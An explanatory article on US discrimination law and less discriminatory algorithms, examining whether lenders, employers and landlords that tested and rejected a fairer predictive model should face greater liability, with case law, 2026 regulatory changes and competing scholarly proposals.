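# Should firms be penalised for considering and rejecting less discriminatory models?

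## What is a less discriminatory model, and how does it enter a lawsuit?

A less discriminatory model is a predictive model that serves a firm's purpose about as well as the one the firm uses, but with a smaller gap between groups in who gets the loan, the job or the home. Much of the literature uses the term "less discriminatory algorithm", or LDA. The idea comes from a long-standing concept in US discrimination law, the less discriminatory alternative, which is any other practice that would serve the firm's legitimate purpose with less disparate impact. Many lenders, employers and landlords now use statistical models to help them decide, and a firm that builds one ordinarily builds several candidates and deploys one. Its rejected models are the candidates it built or tested but chose not to deploy. Some of them may have had smaller gaps, and the firm may still have the test results on file.

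### The law in three steps

Three federal statutes matter most here. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, the Fair Housing Act covers renting, buying and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit.

Plaintiffs can claim disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, or deciding about a person on the basis of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when a lender marks applicants down for being women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule or model disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent. Most of the legal argument over models concerns disparate impact, because a model has no motive for a plaintiff to prove and usually does not take race or sex as an input.

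*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) traces disparate impact doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The employer required a minimum level of schooling and a passing test score for its better jobs, which disproportionately screened out Black workers. The Court held that a neutral practice with such an effect violates Title VII unless business necessity justifies it, and that the workers did not have to prove intent to discriminate.

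1. The plaintiff shows a disparity. For a model the usual measure is selection-rate disparity, the difference between two groups in the share of people approved or selected, in percentage points.
2. The defendant shows business necessity, meaning that it needs the practice for a legitimate aim.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative.

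The third step dates from *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), where the Court described it but did not need it to decide the case. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, with the condition that the employer "refuses to adopt" the alternative.

The steps are the same under each statute, but the wording of the second step differs. An employer must show that its practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", which for a hiring test typically means statistical evidence that the test measures abilities the job requires. Under the housing regulation, the practice must be necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory" interest. The official commentary on the credit regulation long required only "a legitimate business need". Courts have also disagreed about whether the alternative must be equally effective or comparably effective, and about how much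 extra cost a defendant must bear. They agree that a hypothetical alternative is not enough and that the plaintiff needs evidence that the alternative would reduce the disparity.

The strength of this framework's legal basis depends on the field. In employment, the framework is written into the statute. In housing, it rests on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities* and on a regulation that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to remove in January 2026, which would leave the doctrine to the courts. HUD explained its objection in a supplementary notice that August (HUD, 2026), with reference to the parallel rules for recipients of federal money. It argued that an organisation that fears liability for unintended disparities has to study race and may end up using it to even out the results, which the Constitution forbids.

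Credit is the most contested of the three. Lower courts have consistently allowed disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether the Act permits them. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation under the Act, removed the "effects test" on which such claims had relied. The new rule also states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in October to undo the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents them. Fourteen state attorneys general had meanwhile issued guidance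 saying that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending, and the National Fair Housing Alliance welcomed it (NFHA, 2026). So a lender today may be more likely to face the three steps in a mortgage case under the Fair Housing Act, or in a case under state law, than in a federal case about a car loan.

### Why a firm has more than one model to choose from

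Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It starts with records of what it knew about past borrowers when they applied and whether they later repaid. During training, a computer procedure adjusts the model until its predictions fit the outcomes in those records. The finished model takes a new applicant's details and returns a prediction, which the lender uses to approve or refuse the application.

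Nobody can observe creditworthiness directly, so a lender building a credit model has to pick a stand-in, such as whether a borrower misses payments after six months. The lender also chooses which records to use, how to fill the gaps in them, which facts about applicants to include, what type of model to train and how many times to pass the data through it. Black and colleagues compare the process to a tree in which every choice is a branch and the leaves are finished models. Developers routinely try several branches to improve accuracy. Unless they also measure each model's disparity, they have no particular reason to end up with a model that has a small one.

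To compare candidates, the lender needs data that was not used to train any of them, because a model can score well on its training data by memorising it. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives the extreme case of a rule that approves exactly those people in one file who turned out to be good risks, and everybody in a second file. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first file and has zero disparity on the second, but no lender could run a business on it. Developers therefore keep some data, called held-out data, out of training and use it to estimate how a model will perform on new people.

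Measuring accuracy and disparity also requires different data once a model is in use. Disparity requires only a list of decisions and each applicant's group. Accuracy requires outcomes, which take time to observe for the people the lender approved and may never be known for the people it refused. An examiner can therefore recompute a deployed model's disparity on real applicants, but must rely largely on the older file to assess its accuracy.

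Candidate models with the same accuracy can have different disparities because accuracy depends on how many mistakes a model makes, not on whom they affect. Black and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gets one of ten people wrong. There are ten such models, each wrong about a different person, and all are 90% accurate. With thousands of people, there are enormously many ways to distribute the same number of mistakes, and some put more of them on one group than others do. Model multiplicity is the existence of many models that have about the same accuracy but treat individuals and groups differently.

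Whether two models perform "about the same" depends on the performance tolerance, which is the largest difference in predictive performance at which they still count as equally good. The technical literature writes it as ε. Models at 85.0% and 84.3% count as equally good if the tolerance is one percentage point, but not if it is half a point. Black and colleagues would set the tolerance by context, and count two models as equivalent when the organisation that deploys them could swap one for the other without noticing an operational difference. A wider tolerance lets more candidates qualify as less discriminatory models, so the choice of ε partly settles the legal question before anyone argues about the law.

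Black and colleagues say that multiplicity almost always leaves room for a smaller gap. They cite a study of a criminal risk tool in which Amanda Coston and others found models within 1% of the original's accuracy whose selection-rate disparity between racial groups was more than 10% lower. They also accept that a large reduction is not guaranteed, because a model that makes few mistakes has few to redistribute. Laufer and colleagues show mathematically that if one group repays more often than the other, no model above a certain level of performance can have zero disparity. They expect this limit to matter only at levels of performance that real models rarely reach. Their result concerns which models are possible, though, and a developer may not be able to find a possible model by ordinary training.

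### A lender with two models

Suppose a lender has narrowed its candidate models to two. It tests both on held-out data from 2,000 past applicants, 1,000 in group 1 and 1,000 in group 2, and both are 85% accurate. Model A approves 600 people in group 1 and 450 in group 2, so its selection-rate disparity is 60% minus 45%, or 15 percentage points. Model B approves 580 and 500, a disparity of 8 points. The lender deploys A and keeps the test report on B.

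Both models make 300 mistakes on 2,000 people, an error rate of 15%. The table shows one way those mistakes could be distributed, assuming that 580 people in group 1 and 520 in group 2 are actually good risks and that the lender knows the outcome for everyone in the file.

| | A, group 1 | A, group 2 | B, group 1 | B, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 450 | 580 | 500 |
| Approved, but would default | 80 | 45 | 75 | 65 |
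| Refused, but would repay | 60 | 115 | 75 | 85 |
| Total mistakes | 140 | 160 | 150 | 150 |

The two models are equally accurate, but they affect the borrowers and the lender differently. On these numbers, A turns away 115 good borrowers in group 2, while B turns away 85. However, B refuses 15 more good borrowers in group 1 than A does, and it is worse for the lender because it approves 140 people who would default, compared with A's 125. A perfectly accurate model would have a disparity of 6 points here because the groups repay at different rates.

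Suppose that A refuses an applicant from group 2, who sues. At step one the applicant cites the 15 points. At step two the lender answers that it has to predict default somehow and that A does so with 85% accuracy. At step three the applicant needs an alternative model, which can come from an expert or from the lender's own files. Having an expert build one after the fact takes money, skill and access to the lender's data. Laufer and colleagues also stress that by the time of the trial there may be no unseen data left on which to test the expert's model, so the court has to judge by other means whether it would work on new people. The lender's files already contain model B, which the lender tested on held-out data before the dispute.

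### What the report on model B could do in court

The applicant might use the report in several ways that are easy to confuse, and a legal rule could allow some of them but not others.

One question is admissibility, or whether the court may consider the report at all. The usual standard is low, since evidence need only make a disputed fact more or less likely, and the existence of a workable alternative is such a fact. But the applicant first has to obtain the report, and the lender may resist handing it over or claim that it is privileged because lawyers directed the testing. Admitting the report does not settle how much it proves.

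The party with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. At step three that party is the applicant, and the report helps to meet the burden by showing that B is more than hypothetical. It would help the applicant more if producing the report shifted the burden to the lender. The lender would then have to explain why it preferred A, and would lose if it could not. Black and colleagues would place a burden on the lender earlier, at step two, by requiring it to show that it had reasonably searched for less discriminatory models. This proposal is usually called a duty to search.

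Neither of these settles liability. The court must also find that B was a less discriminatory alternative. The lender can contest every part of that finding, including whether a tie at 85% captures what it needs from a model, whether the 7-point improvement would have appeared among new applicants, and whether B had some other fault. If a rule made the report enough to establish liability by itself, the lender could not raise any of these objections.

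A court could order the lender to switch to B from now on and still award no damages for past refusals. In employment cases, Section 1981a, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Title 42*, provides damages for intentional discrimination but expressly excludes practices that are unlawful because of their disparate impact. An employer's report on a rejected model could therefore lead to such damages only if it helped prove intent, which would make the case one of disparate treatment. The credit and housing statutes have their own provisions on remedies. An applicant seeking compensation would presumably also have to address the fact that B refuses half of group 2 and might have refused this applicant too.

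Some scholars would count the decision to reject B against the lender, because it knew of a model that was just as accurate and had about half the disparity. Others reply that any firm that searches honestly has to reject models that later prove fairer, and that penalties for doing so would discourage firms from searching.

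## What does present law make of an alternative that a firm knew of and turned down?

Title VII is the only one of the three federal statutes that makes refusing an alternative part of the test. Congress added the words "refuses to adopt" in 1991, and they are now in the U.S. Code's section on *Unlawful employment practices*. Congress did not define refusing. It told courts to take the meaning of an alternative practice from the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided a case that Congress wanted to undo.

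Suppose an employer, rather than a lender, had built models A and B from the earlier example to screen job applicants. It knew that B was as accurate as A and had about half the disparity, but it deployed A. The employer refused B in the ordinary sense of the word, but whether it did so in law depends on how courts read "refused", which they have seldom had to examine closely.

### What counts as refusing

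The Seventh Circuit's *Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006) concerned promotions to police sergeant. Chicago gave an examination in 1994, ranked officers by score and promoted from the top of the list. The city accepted that the ranking had a disparate impact on minority officers, and the officers accepted that the examination was related to the job, so the remaining issue was the alternative. The officers proposed that the city make 30% of the promotions on merit, meaning supervisors' ratings of job performance. A task force appointed by the mayor had recommended the same on 16 January 1997. The city made the disputed promotions on 22 February without following the recommendation, and began using merit in 1998.

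The city won, with one judge dissenting. The majority applied a rule from *Allen v. City of Chicago*, the same court's 2003 decision, that plaintiffs must "demonstrate a viable alternative and give the employer an opportunity to adopt it". The majority reasoned that the city could not have refused a method that did not yet exist. In February 1997 Chicago had a recommendation but no criteria for judging merit and no procedure for applying them to thousands of candidates, and creating both took about nineteen months.

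Judge Williams answered in dissent that Chicago had once gone from recommendation to merit promotions for lieutenants in eight days. Deferring to an employer's own estimate of the time it needs, she wrote, "invites abuse by defendants acting in bad faith". The majority agreed in part, conceding that an alternative does not become unavailable just because the employer has not finished studying it. The Seventh Circuit also held that the trial judge should have admitted evidence of the 1998 promotions, because a practice an employer adopts later may help show that it could have adopted it sooner. On that reasoning, if a firm replaces A with B next year, people whom A turned away this year may be able to use the replacement as evidence.

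Ten years later, the First Circuit examined the word more closely in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016). From 1999 to 2006, the Boston police tested officers' hair for drugs. Over 99% of white people and over 98% of Black people tested negative, a small but statistically significant difference. Ten people who had tested positive for cocaine sued. Their experts said that the test could not always distinguish taking a drug from being near it, and that Black hair was more likely to absorb traces from the surroundings. The plaintiffs proposed keeping the hair test and giving random urine tests to those who failed it. The court thought a jury could find that this alternative would serve the department equally well, as the department already relied on urine tests before reinstating suspended officers.

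The First Circuit considered whether the department had refused the alternative. One possible reading is that an employer refuses an alternative only if it knows that the alternative would meet its needs with less disparate impact. The court objected that a finding of refusal would then amount to a finding of intentional discrimination, which a disparate impact claim does not require. It listed other readings without choosing among them. It might be enough that the alternative was available and the employer did not use it, or the employer might need to have known that it was available, or someone might need to have proposed it specifically, "like a dinner special at a restaurant". The judges also questioned how to interpret the present tense in "refuses". Because neither side had argued these points, they followed the Chicago cases "by default (rather than by decision)".

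The only evidence in the record that the city had an opportunity to adopt the two-stage test was a June 2003 affidavit from the officers' expert, which described it. The court inferred that the city's lawyers received the affidavit that year. It therefore let officers disciplined after that point go to trial on the alternative, but not those disciplined earlier.

So an employer must have had a real chance to adopt the alternative but, at least in the First Circuit, need not have known that it was better. An offer from the other side is one way to prove that chance, but neither decision makes it the only way. The Seventh Circuit considered the city's own task force and earlier practices before finding them insufficient.

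Model B would satisfy nearly all of these readings. The employer built it, tested it and could have deployed it in place of A, and knew of it without needing an affidavit. By contrast, on the reasoning in *Jones*, a model that an expert builds for trial may count only against decisions the employer makes after receiving it. Two employers that deploy the same model A could therefore face different exposure to liability. One that tested B before deploying A could be exposed from the first day, while one that never looked for an alternative could be exposed only from the day somebody gives it one. This is an inference from the two decisions rather than a holding, since neither involved a finished alternative in the employer's own files.

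The First Circuit may have moved too quickly from knowledge to intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court distinguished acting "because of" an effect on a group from acting "in spite of" it. An employer can know that B has the smaller disparity and still pick A because A is easier to maintain. Its knowledge would be evidence of intent, possibly strong evidence, but not intent itself. Courts could require knowledge as part of refusal and still keep disparate impact separate from disparate treatment.

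### Who has to prove it, and what the proof is for

In the early cases, the employer had to address alternatives as part of its own defence. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), the Fourth Circuit considered a tobacco company whose seniority rules kept Black workers in the departments to which it had once confined them. The court held that to establish business necessity, the employer had to show, among other things, that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact.

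In *Albemarle* (1975), the Supreme Court first described the third step and moved this burden to the worker. The Court added that proof of a suitable alternative would be evidence that the employer was using its test as a "pretext" for discrimination, so an alternative was relevant partly because it could indicate the employer's motive.

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), about jobs at an Alaskan salmon cannery, made cases harder for workers in two ways. The employer had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, while the worker had to persuade the court that the justification failed. The Court also tied refusal to motive, saying that an employer that turned down an equally effective alternative would undermine its claim to have acted for nondiscriminatory reasons.

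Congress first tried to reverse the decision in 1990, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill. The 1991 Act returned the burden of persuasion on business necessity to the employer. It left the worker to "demonstrate" the alternative, which Congress defined to include both producing evidence and persuading. Proposals to shift more of this burden to firms that rejected a less discriminatory model would therefore conflict with the statute's text in employment cases, though not necessarily elsewhere.

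The 1991 Act also changed the legal role of refusal, although its text supports two readings. Congress made refusal a separate route to liability and did not mention motive, which supports the view that a worker who proves the alternative and the refusal has won, whatever the employer was thinking. But Congress also told courts to apply the law of 4 June 1989 to alternatives, and that law included *Albemarle* and its remark about pretext, which suggests that motive may still matter.

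The Justice Department took the second view in June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion, written for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, treats disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent. An employer would have to show only that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Most selection methods would meet that test, so cases would depend mainly on step three. At that step, refusing an alternative supports an inference of discrimination only if the alternative is equally effective and has no downside. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer's judgement prevails.

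Even on this narrow reading, a report on a rejected model could hurt an employer. A record of turning down a model with the same accuracy, the same cost and half the disparity is close to the example from which the Office of Legal Counsel would infer intent. A finding of intent would also allow damages. But few pairs of models are so evenly matched. B passes 15 more people who would turn out badly than A does, so an employer might say that its choice is at least debatable.

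*Griggs* is a difficulty for the opinion because the employer lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges that finding but replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at the company. The opinion's reading also conflicts with that of the First Circuit, which declined to read "refuses" in a way that would turn the third step into proof of intent. The opinion's best recent support is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a results-based provision of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that suggest intentional discrimination. Whether the Court would extend that reasoning to Title VII is an open question.

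The opinion does not bind judges. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note to employers from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, says the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. The National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, still tells workers that the last step is to show that a different policy would meet the employer's needs, and it does not mention motive.

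### The search that the Uniform Guidelines expected

For almost fifty years, federal agencies have told employers to look for alternatives before anybody sues. In 1978, four agencies jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain how an employer should validate a test by gathering evidence that it predicts or measures job performance. Under one provision, which a rejected candidate relied on in *Price v. City of Chicago*, an employer with two "substantially equally valid" procedures available should use the one that "has been demonstrated to have the lesser adverse impact". Adverse impact is the Guidelines' term for disparate impact.

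Under the same provision, an employer that carries out a validity study should investigate suitable alternatives as part of the study. If someone shows the employer another procedure, with evidence that it is valid and has less impact, the employer should investigate that too. Under the Guidelines, the employer should also keep a written record of the alternatives investigated, the evidence of their impact and the conclusions reached. An employer that did all this would create something very like the report on model B. In return, it would get some protection, because an employer that has made a reasonable effort to learn of alternatives and has validated its test can keep using the test until it is due for review.

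This is the closest federal employment law has come to a general duty to search, but it was never as firm as a statutory duty. The Guidelines set out what employers "should" do, and courts have given them varying weight. In *Jones*, the First Circuit saw no reason to consult the EEOC's technical guidance once it was satisfied that the hair test was accurate for the great majority of officers.

The Guidelines are close to disappearing. The Office of Legal Counsel called them unlawful, objecting among other things that one type of validity study has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. In July the federal government's personnel office removed references to them from its hiring rules (OPM, 2026). The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) took effect on 26 October and, according to HR Daily Advisor (2026), removed the department's copy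 of the Guidelines, which had applied to federal contractors.

The EEOC is moving more slowly to rescind its copy. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported a plan to issue a final rescission in November, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. On that timetable, the EEOC's text remains in place in December 2026, though the agency no longer defends it. The record-keeping rules are on a separate timetable and need a round of public comment first. In June, DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported that the White House had renewed approval for them until June 2029.

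Rescinding the Guidelines would not change the clause in the statute, but employers would lose an official instruction to look for alternatives and an official method of defending themselves. According to the National Law Review, some courts may keep using the Guidelines' principles because they reflect decades of testing research and case law.

### Housing and credit

Neither the Fair Housing Act nor the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains a clause about refusing alternatives. Under HUD's housing regulation, a plaintiff can win at the third step even if the defendant neither knew of the less discriminatory alternative nor turned it down. The regulation therefore treats a mortgage lender that rejected a less discriminatory model the same as one that never built it, although the plaintiff has much better evidence against the lender that rejected it.

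If HUD goes through with removing the regulation, courts will have to rely on *Inclusive Communities*. There the Supreme Court required "an available alternative practice", a phrase it borrowed from its Title VII cases, and a defendant could argue that the rest of the Title VII case law on opportunity should apply too. Removal might also reopen the question of who bears the burden of proof on alternatives. Before HUD settled that question in 2013, some appeals courts required the defendant in a housing case to show that no less discriminatory alternative would suffice.

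In credit, the test used to be whether the lender could reasonably meet its business need as well by less disparate means. That test came from the official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and it did not mention refusal either. The CFPB's new rule removed that language, so a plaintiff must now persuade a court that the Act itself covers disparate impact. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide that for themselves and no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

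The new rule could still protect lenders if a court strikes it down, because the Act shields a lender from liability for anything it did in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule, even if the rule is later held invalid. A lender that rejects model B while the rule is in force might invoke that provision, whatever the outcome of the National Urban League's lawsuit. It is less clear whether the rejection would count as "in conformity with" the rule, since the rule permits lenders to ignore disparate impact but does not require them to.

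### Who can still sue in December 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law, which leaves enforcement mainly to private plaintiffs and the states. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to review open ones. The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the credit statute against many non-bank lenders, has also ended its disparate impact enforcement.

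| | Employment | Housing and mortgages | Other credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Title VII | Fair Housing Act | Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
| Source of the rule on alternatives | The statute | Court decisions, and a regulation that HUD has proposed to remove | Lower court decisions; the CFPB has removed its own rule |
| Can a private plaintiff still bring a disparate impact claim? | Yes, after filing a charge with the EEOC | Yes | Yes, but the lender can argue that the Act does not allow it |
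| Time limit for a private plaintiff | 180 days to file the charge, or 300 where a state agency also has authority | Two years to sue | Five years to sue |

A worker must still go through the EEOC, but the agency cannot block the claim by declining to investigate. If it declines, it closes the file and issues a notice, and the worker then has 90 days to sue. The worker does lose the agency's help in getting the employer's records before suing, which may be a serious loss for a plaintiff who does not know that model B exists.

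Several states are moving the other way. California's civil rights regulator adopted employment rules on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025. Under these rules, evidence of testing for bias, the lack of such evidence, the test results and the employer's response to them are all relevant to a claim or a defence. A court could therefore count a search for alternatives in the employer's favour and its response to model B against it. California's housing law goes further than federal law by requiring the defendant to prove that no feasible alternative would serve its purpose at least as well with a less discriminatory effect. A landlord whose records include model B but no reason for rejecting it would struggle to prove this.

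New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted its own disparate impact rules in December 2025. They cover employment, housing and lending, and apply to automated tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using artificial intelligence in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups.

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million after the Massachusetts attorney general alleged, among other things, that it had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. Failing to test can therefore itself create liability under state law, which partly offsets the advantage that the federal employment cases seem to give to a firm that never looked for disparities.

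### How long the report on model B stays dangerous

The time limit for a claim runs from the decision about the applicant, not from the day the firm chose between its models. In *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), the Supreme Court held that an employer can violate Title VII each time it uses a selection method with a disparate impact, even if it adopted the method long before. Each use of a model can therefore lead to a new claim, and the old test report remains relevant to all of them.

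Suppose a lender rejects model B in December 2026 and uses model A until December 2029. If it refuses someone a car loan in the last week, that applicant has until December 2034 to sue under the credit statute, if that statute allows the claim. By then the report on B would be eight years old. If the lender refused the applicant a mortgage that week instead, the deadline under the Fair Housing Act would be December 2031.

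Record-keeping periods are shorter, and the rules do not fit rejected models well. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep an application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months after they notify the applicant of the decision. This arguably does not cover a model that the lender never used on any applicant. The EEOC's general rule requires employers to keep personnel records for one year, or until the case ends if someone files a charge. California's period for employment records is four years, and those records include data used to develop or customise an automated system for a particular employer, which could include the tests on B.

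In many cases, then, a firm could lawfully discard the report until it reasonably expected a lawsuit. After that it would have to keep the report, because courts punish the destruction of evidence. The National Law Review warns employers that this duty to preserve evidence continues even when a record-keeping rule ends, and that validation records may be their best defence. It advises them to keep analysing their data, but under the direction of lawyers, so that the results are harder for plaintiffs to obtain.

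### When a vendor built the model

Many employers buy their screening software, and the vendor may have tested and rejected model B without telling them. Under the reasoning in *Adams* and *Jones*, such an employer can say that it never had an opportunity to adopt B. Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, and a software vendor is not obviously any of these. Derek Mobley is trying one way round this problem in *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He says that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and that its software screened him out because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of the hiring decision to it. In May 2025 she gave preliminary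 approval for the age claims to go forward as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated or what alternatives Workday knew of. The court may never need to consider alternatives for the age claims, because the age discrimination statute requires only that an employer relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the Supreme Court has said that this test does not include an inquiry into alternatives. The agency theory could matter a good deal for race claims. The law ordinarily attributes to a principal what its agent knows about the work it does for the principal, so a court that treats the vendor as an agent might also treat the employer as knowing about B. To find out about B before a lawsuit, an employer would have to ask its vendor which other models it tested.

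## What is the case for counting a rejected model against the firm?

The court decisions on refusing an alternative concern police promotions and hair tests, and they don't settle what should happen to a firm that builds model B, tests it and then deploys model A. Two law review articles propose answers that centre on the rejected model. Black and colleagues would widen firms' liability by making the firm justify its choice. Scherer, King and Mrkonich (2019), in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, would narrow liability by holding an employer liable for past decisions only if it had considered the fairer model and rejected it.

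### A lawsuit over a loan

Black and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an imaginary case. A woman sues a lender that turned down her application, alleging that the lender relied on a racially discriminatory model. She first shows a disparate impact, for example by proving that the model approves disproportionately few Black applicants.

The lender then has to justify the model, and the proposal would require it to prove more. It would have to show that the model advances a legitimate business need, defend how it measured performance, and show that it had reasonably searched for less discriminatory models before deployment. Its evidence might be development records, such as tests of how the disparity changed with different combinations of facts about applicants. The woman could answer that the lender skipped easy and obvious steps, such as comparing the disparities of different candidate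 models.

According to one short passage, a less discriminatory model that a company found but decided not to deploy "might be evidence" that the company knew of a model that would have served its purpose with less disparate effect and refused to use it. The company would then "bear the burden of showing that business necessity required it" to deploy the more discriminatory one. The court would decide, on all the evidence, whether the search was reasonable and whether a viable alternative outweighed the claim of necessity. If the company won on both points, the woman suing it could still try to prove that it had overlooked some other alternative.

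The lender does not lose automatically at any point in this case. The passage also assumes that the company has already found a less discriminatory model, which a real lender would dispute. It could argue that B is not equivalent to A because B approves more people who would default. Black and colleagues do not say which side would have to prove that B qualifies. If the applicant must prove it, the lender has to defend its choice only after she has shown that B would have served about as well. If the lender must disprove it, every candidate in its files with a smaller disparity could require a defence. The passage better fits the first, narrower reading.

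Black and colleagues thought courts could adopt their approach in employment cases under the existing statute. They wanted HUD and the CFPB to amend their regulations for housing and credit. Both agencies have since moved in the opposite direction, so for now the proposal depends on judges and the states. The EEOC came close to the same position in 2023 guidance, which Black and colleagues quote, when it warned that failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm considered during development "may give rise to liability". The agency has since stopped pursuing disparate impact cases.

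### What Scherer and colleagues proposed

King and Mrkonich were lawyers at Littler Mendelson, a firm that represents employers, and the article is partly about what discourages employers from using algorithms. Scherer and colleagues point out that many training procedures make small adjustments to a model until no further small adjustment improves it. The result is the best among similar models but not necessarily the best possible, and two runs on the same data can produce different models. A worker's expert may therefore always be able to find a model that is at least as accurate as the employer's and has less disparate impact.

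If that happens, Scherer and colleagues think a court could reasonably order the employer to change its model from then on. But they call it "punitive" to grant relief for past decisions because of an algorithm the employer had not known about. In their view, a worker facing an otherwise valid model should win on past decisions only by proving four things:

1. The employer considered and rejected an alternative modelling methodology.
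2. The alternative would have served the employer's legitimate interest in selecting suitable candidates.
3. It would have reasonably improved the selection rate of the worker's group.
4. It would not have unreasonably reduced the employer's ability to select the best candidates.

The last two conditions depend on whether the rejection was "objectively unreasonable". An employer that never considered another model would owe nothing for the past. If it avoided looking for one because it wanted to discriminate, the worker could bring a disparate treatment claim instead.

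Black and colleagues describe this proposal accurately but disagree with it. They would excuse an employer's ignorance only if the employer had made a reasonable search. They also say that a worker who wins an order limited to the future should still count as the winning party, and so be able to recover lawyers' fees.

Laufer and colleagues cite the same article, by Scherer and colleagues, for a different suggestion, that firms be punished when a model they "considered and rejected" later proves fairer. After running experiments on how firms might search for fairer models, Laufer and colleagues write that "it may not be a good idea to punish firms" in such cases.

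The citation is only partly fair. Scherer and colleagues make liability for the past depend on whether the employer considered the alternative, so an employer that searches for alternatives takes a risk it could avoid by not searching. But they proposed this condition to protect employers, and they used the word "punitive" to argue against liability. They also require the worker to show that the rejection was unreasonable. Showing only that the rejected model turned out fairer, the case that worries Laufer and colleagues, would not be enough.

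Scherer and colleagues also refer to an alternative "algorithm" when explaining their test, but the test itself refers to a "modeling methodology". Suppose a lender retrains the same type of model a hundred times with different random starting points and keeps one. It has rejected 99 models but arguably hasn't rejected a methodology. Laufer and colleagues simulated searches of roughly this kind, so under the "methodology" wording, the rule they criticise would not apply to the firms they have in mind.

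The criticism applies more directly to the passage in Black and colleagues, under which a rejected model would count against a firm in addition to its other obligations. Solon Barocas co-wrote both that article and the paper by Laufer and colleagues. The two positions are compatible if the passage means only that the firm must give a good reason for its choice.

### Six rules, from mild to severe

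Counting a rejected model against a firm could mean anything from letting a judge read the test report to increasing the damages. The table lists six possible rules for the lender that rejected B, roughly in order of severity.

| Rule | Effect of the report on B | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | The court weighs it with everything else, and the applicant still has to prove her case | Scherer and colleagues, who make rejection one of four things to prove; compatible with Laufer and colleagues |
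| Shifted burden | The lender must prove that it needed A rather than B, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced | Black and colleagues |
| Presumption of liability | The court assumes that the lender broke the law unless the lender proves otherwise | None of these authors |
| Automatic liability | The lender loses, whatever its reasons | None of these authors |
| Proof of intent | The rejection shows a discriminatory purpose, and the case becomes one of disparate treatment | The Office of Legal Counsel, as an inference, if B is equally effective and has no downside |
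| Higher damages | The lender pays more than one that never knew of B | None of these authors |

The presumption in the table is stronger than an ordinary presumption in federal court, which requires the other side only to produce some evidence. It is also harsher than a shifted burden, under which the applicant may still have to show that B was a workable alternative. Here, the lender would be treated as at fault on the report alone until it cleared itself.

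Laufer and colleagues oppose punishment, but they do not suggest hiding the report on B from the court. They would judge whether a firm did wrong on the data it had before deployment, and the report is that kind of evidence. They also write that if a plaintiff finds a significant improvement, a court might conclude that the firm's own search was not thorough enough.

Black and colleagues make one argument close to the intent rule. They say that if a plaintiff proves an alternative at step three and the defendant still refuses to adopt it, the refusal might suggest discriminatory intent. This argument does not cover a firm choosing among candidate models during development. They also criticise the Supreme Court for bringing "pretext" into *Albemarle*, because disparate impact is about effects, not motives.

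### The lender knew

Before the lender deployed A, it had a report estimating that B would be just as accurate with about half the disparity. A lender that never built B would have caused the same harm to applicants in group 2 without knowing the harm was avoidable. Many areas of law treat knowing harm as worse than accidental harm, and Scherer and colleagues rely on a similar distinction when they object to liability for an alternative the employer did not know about.

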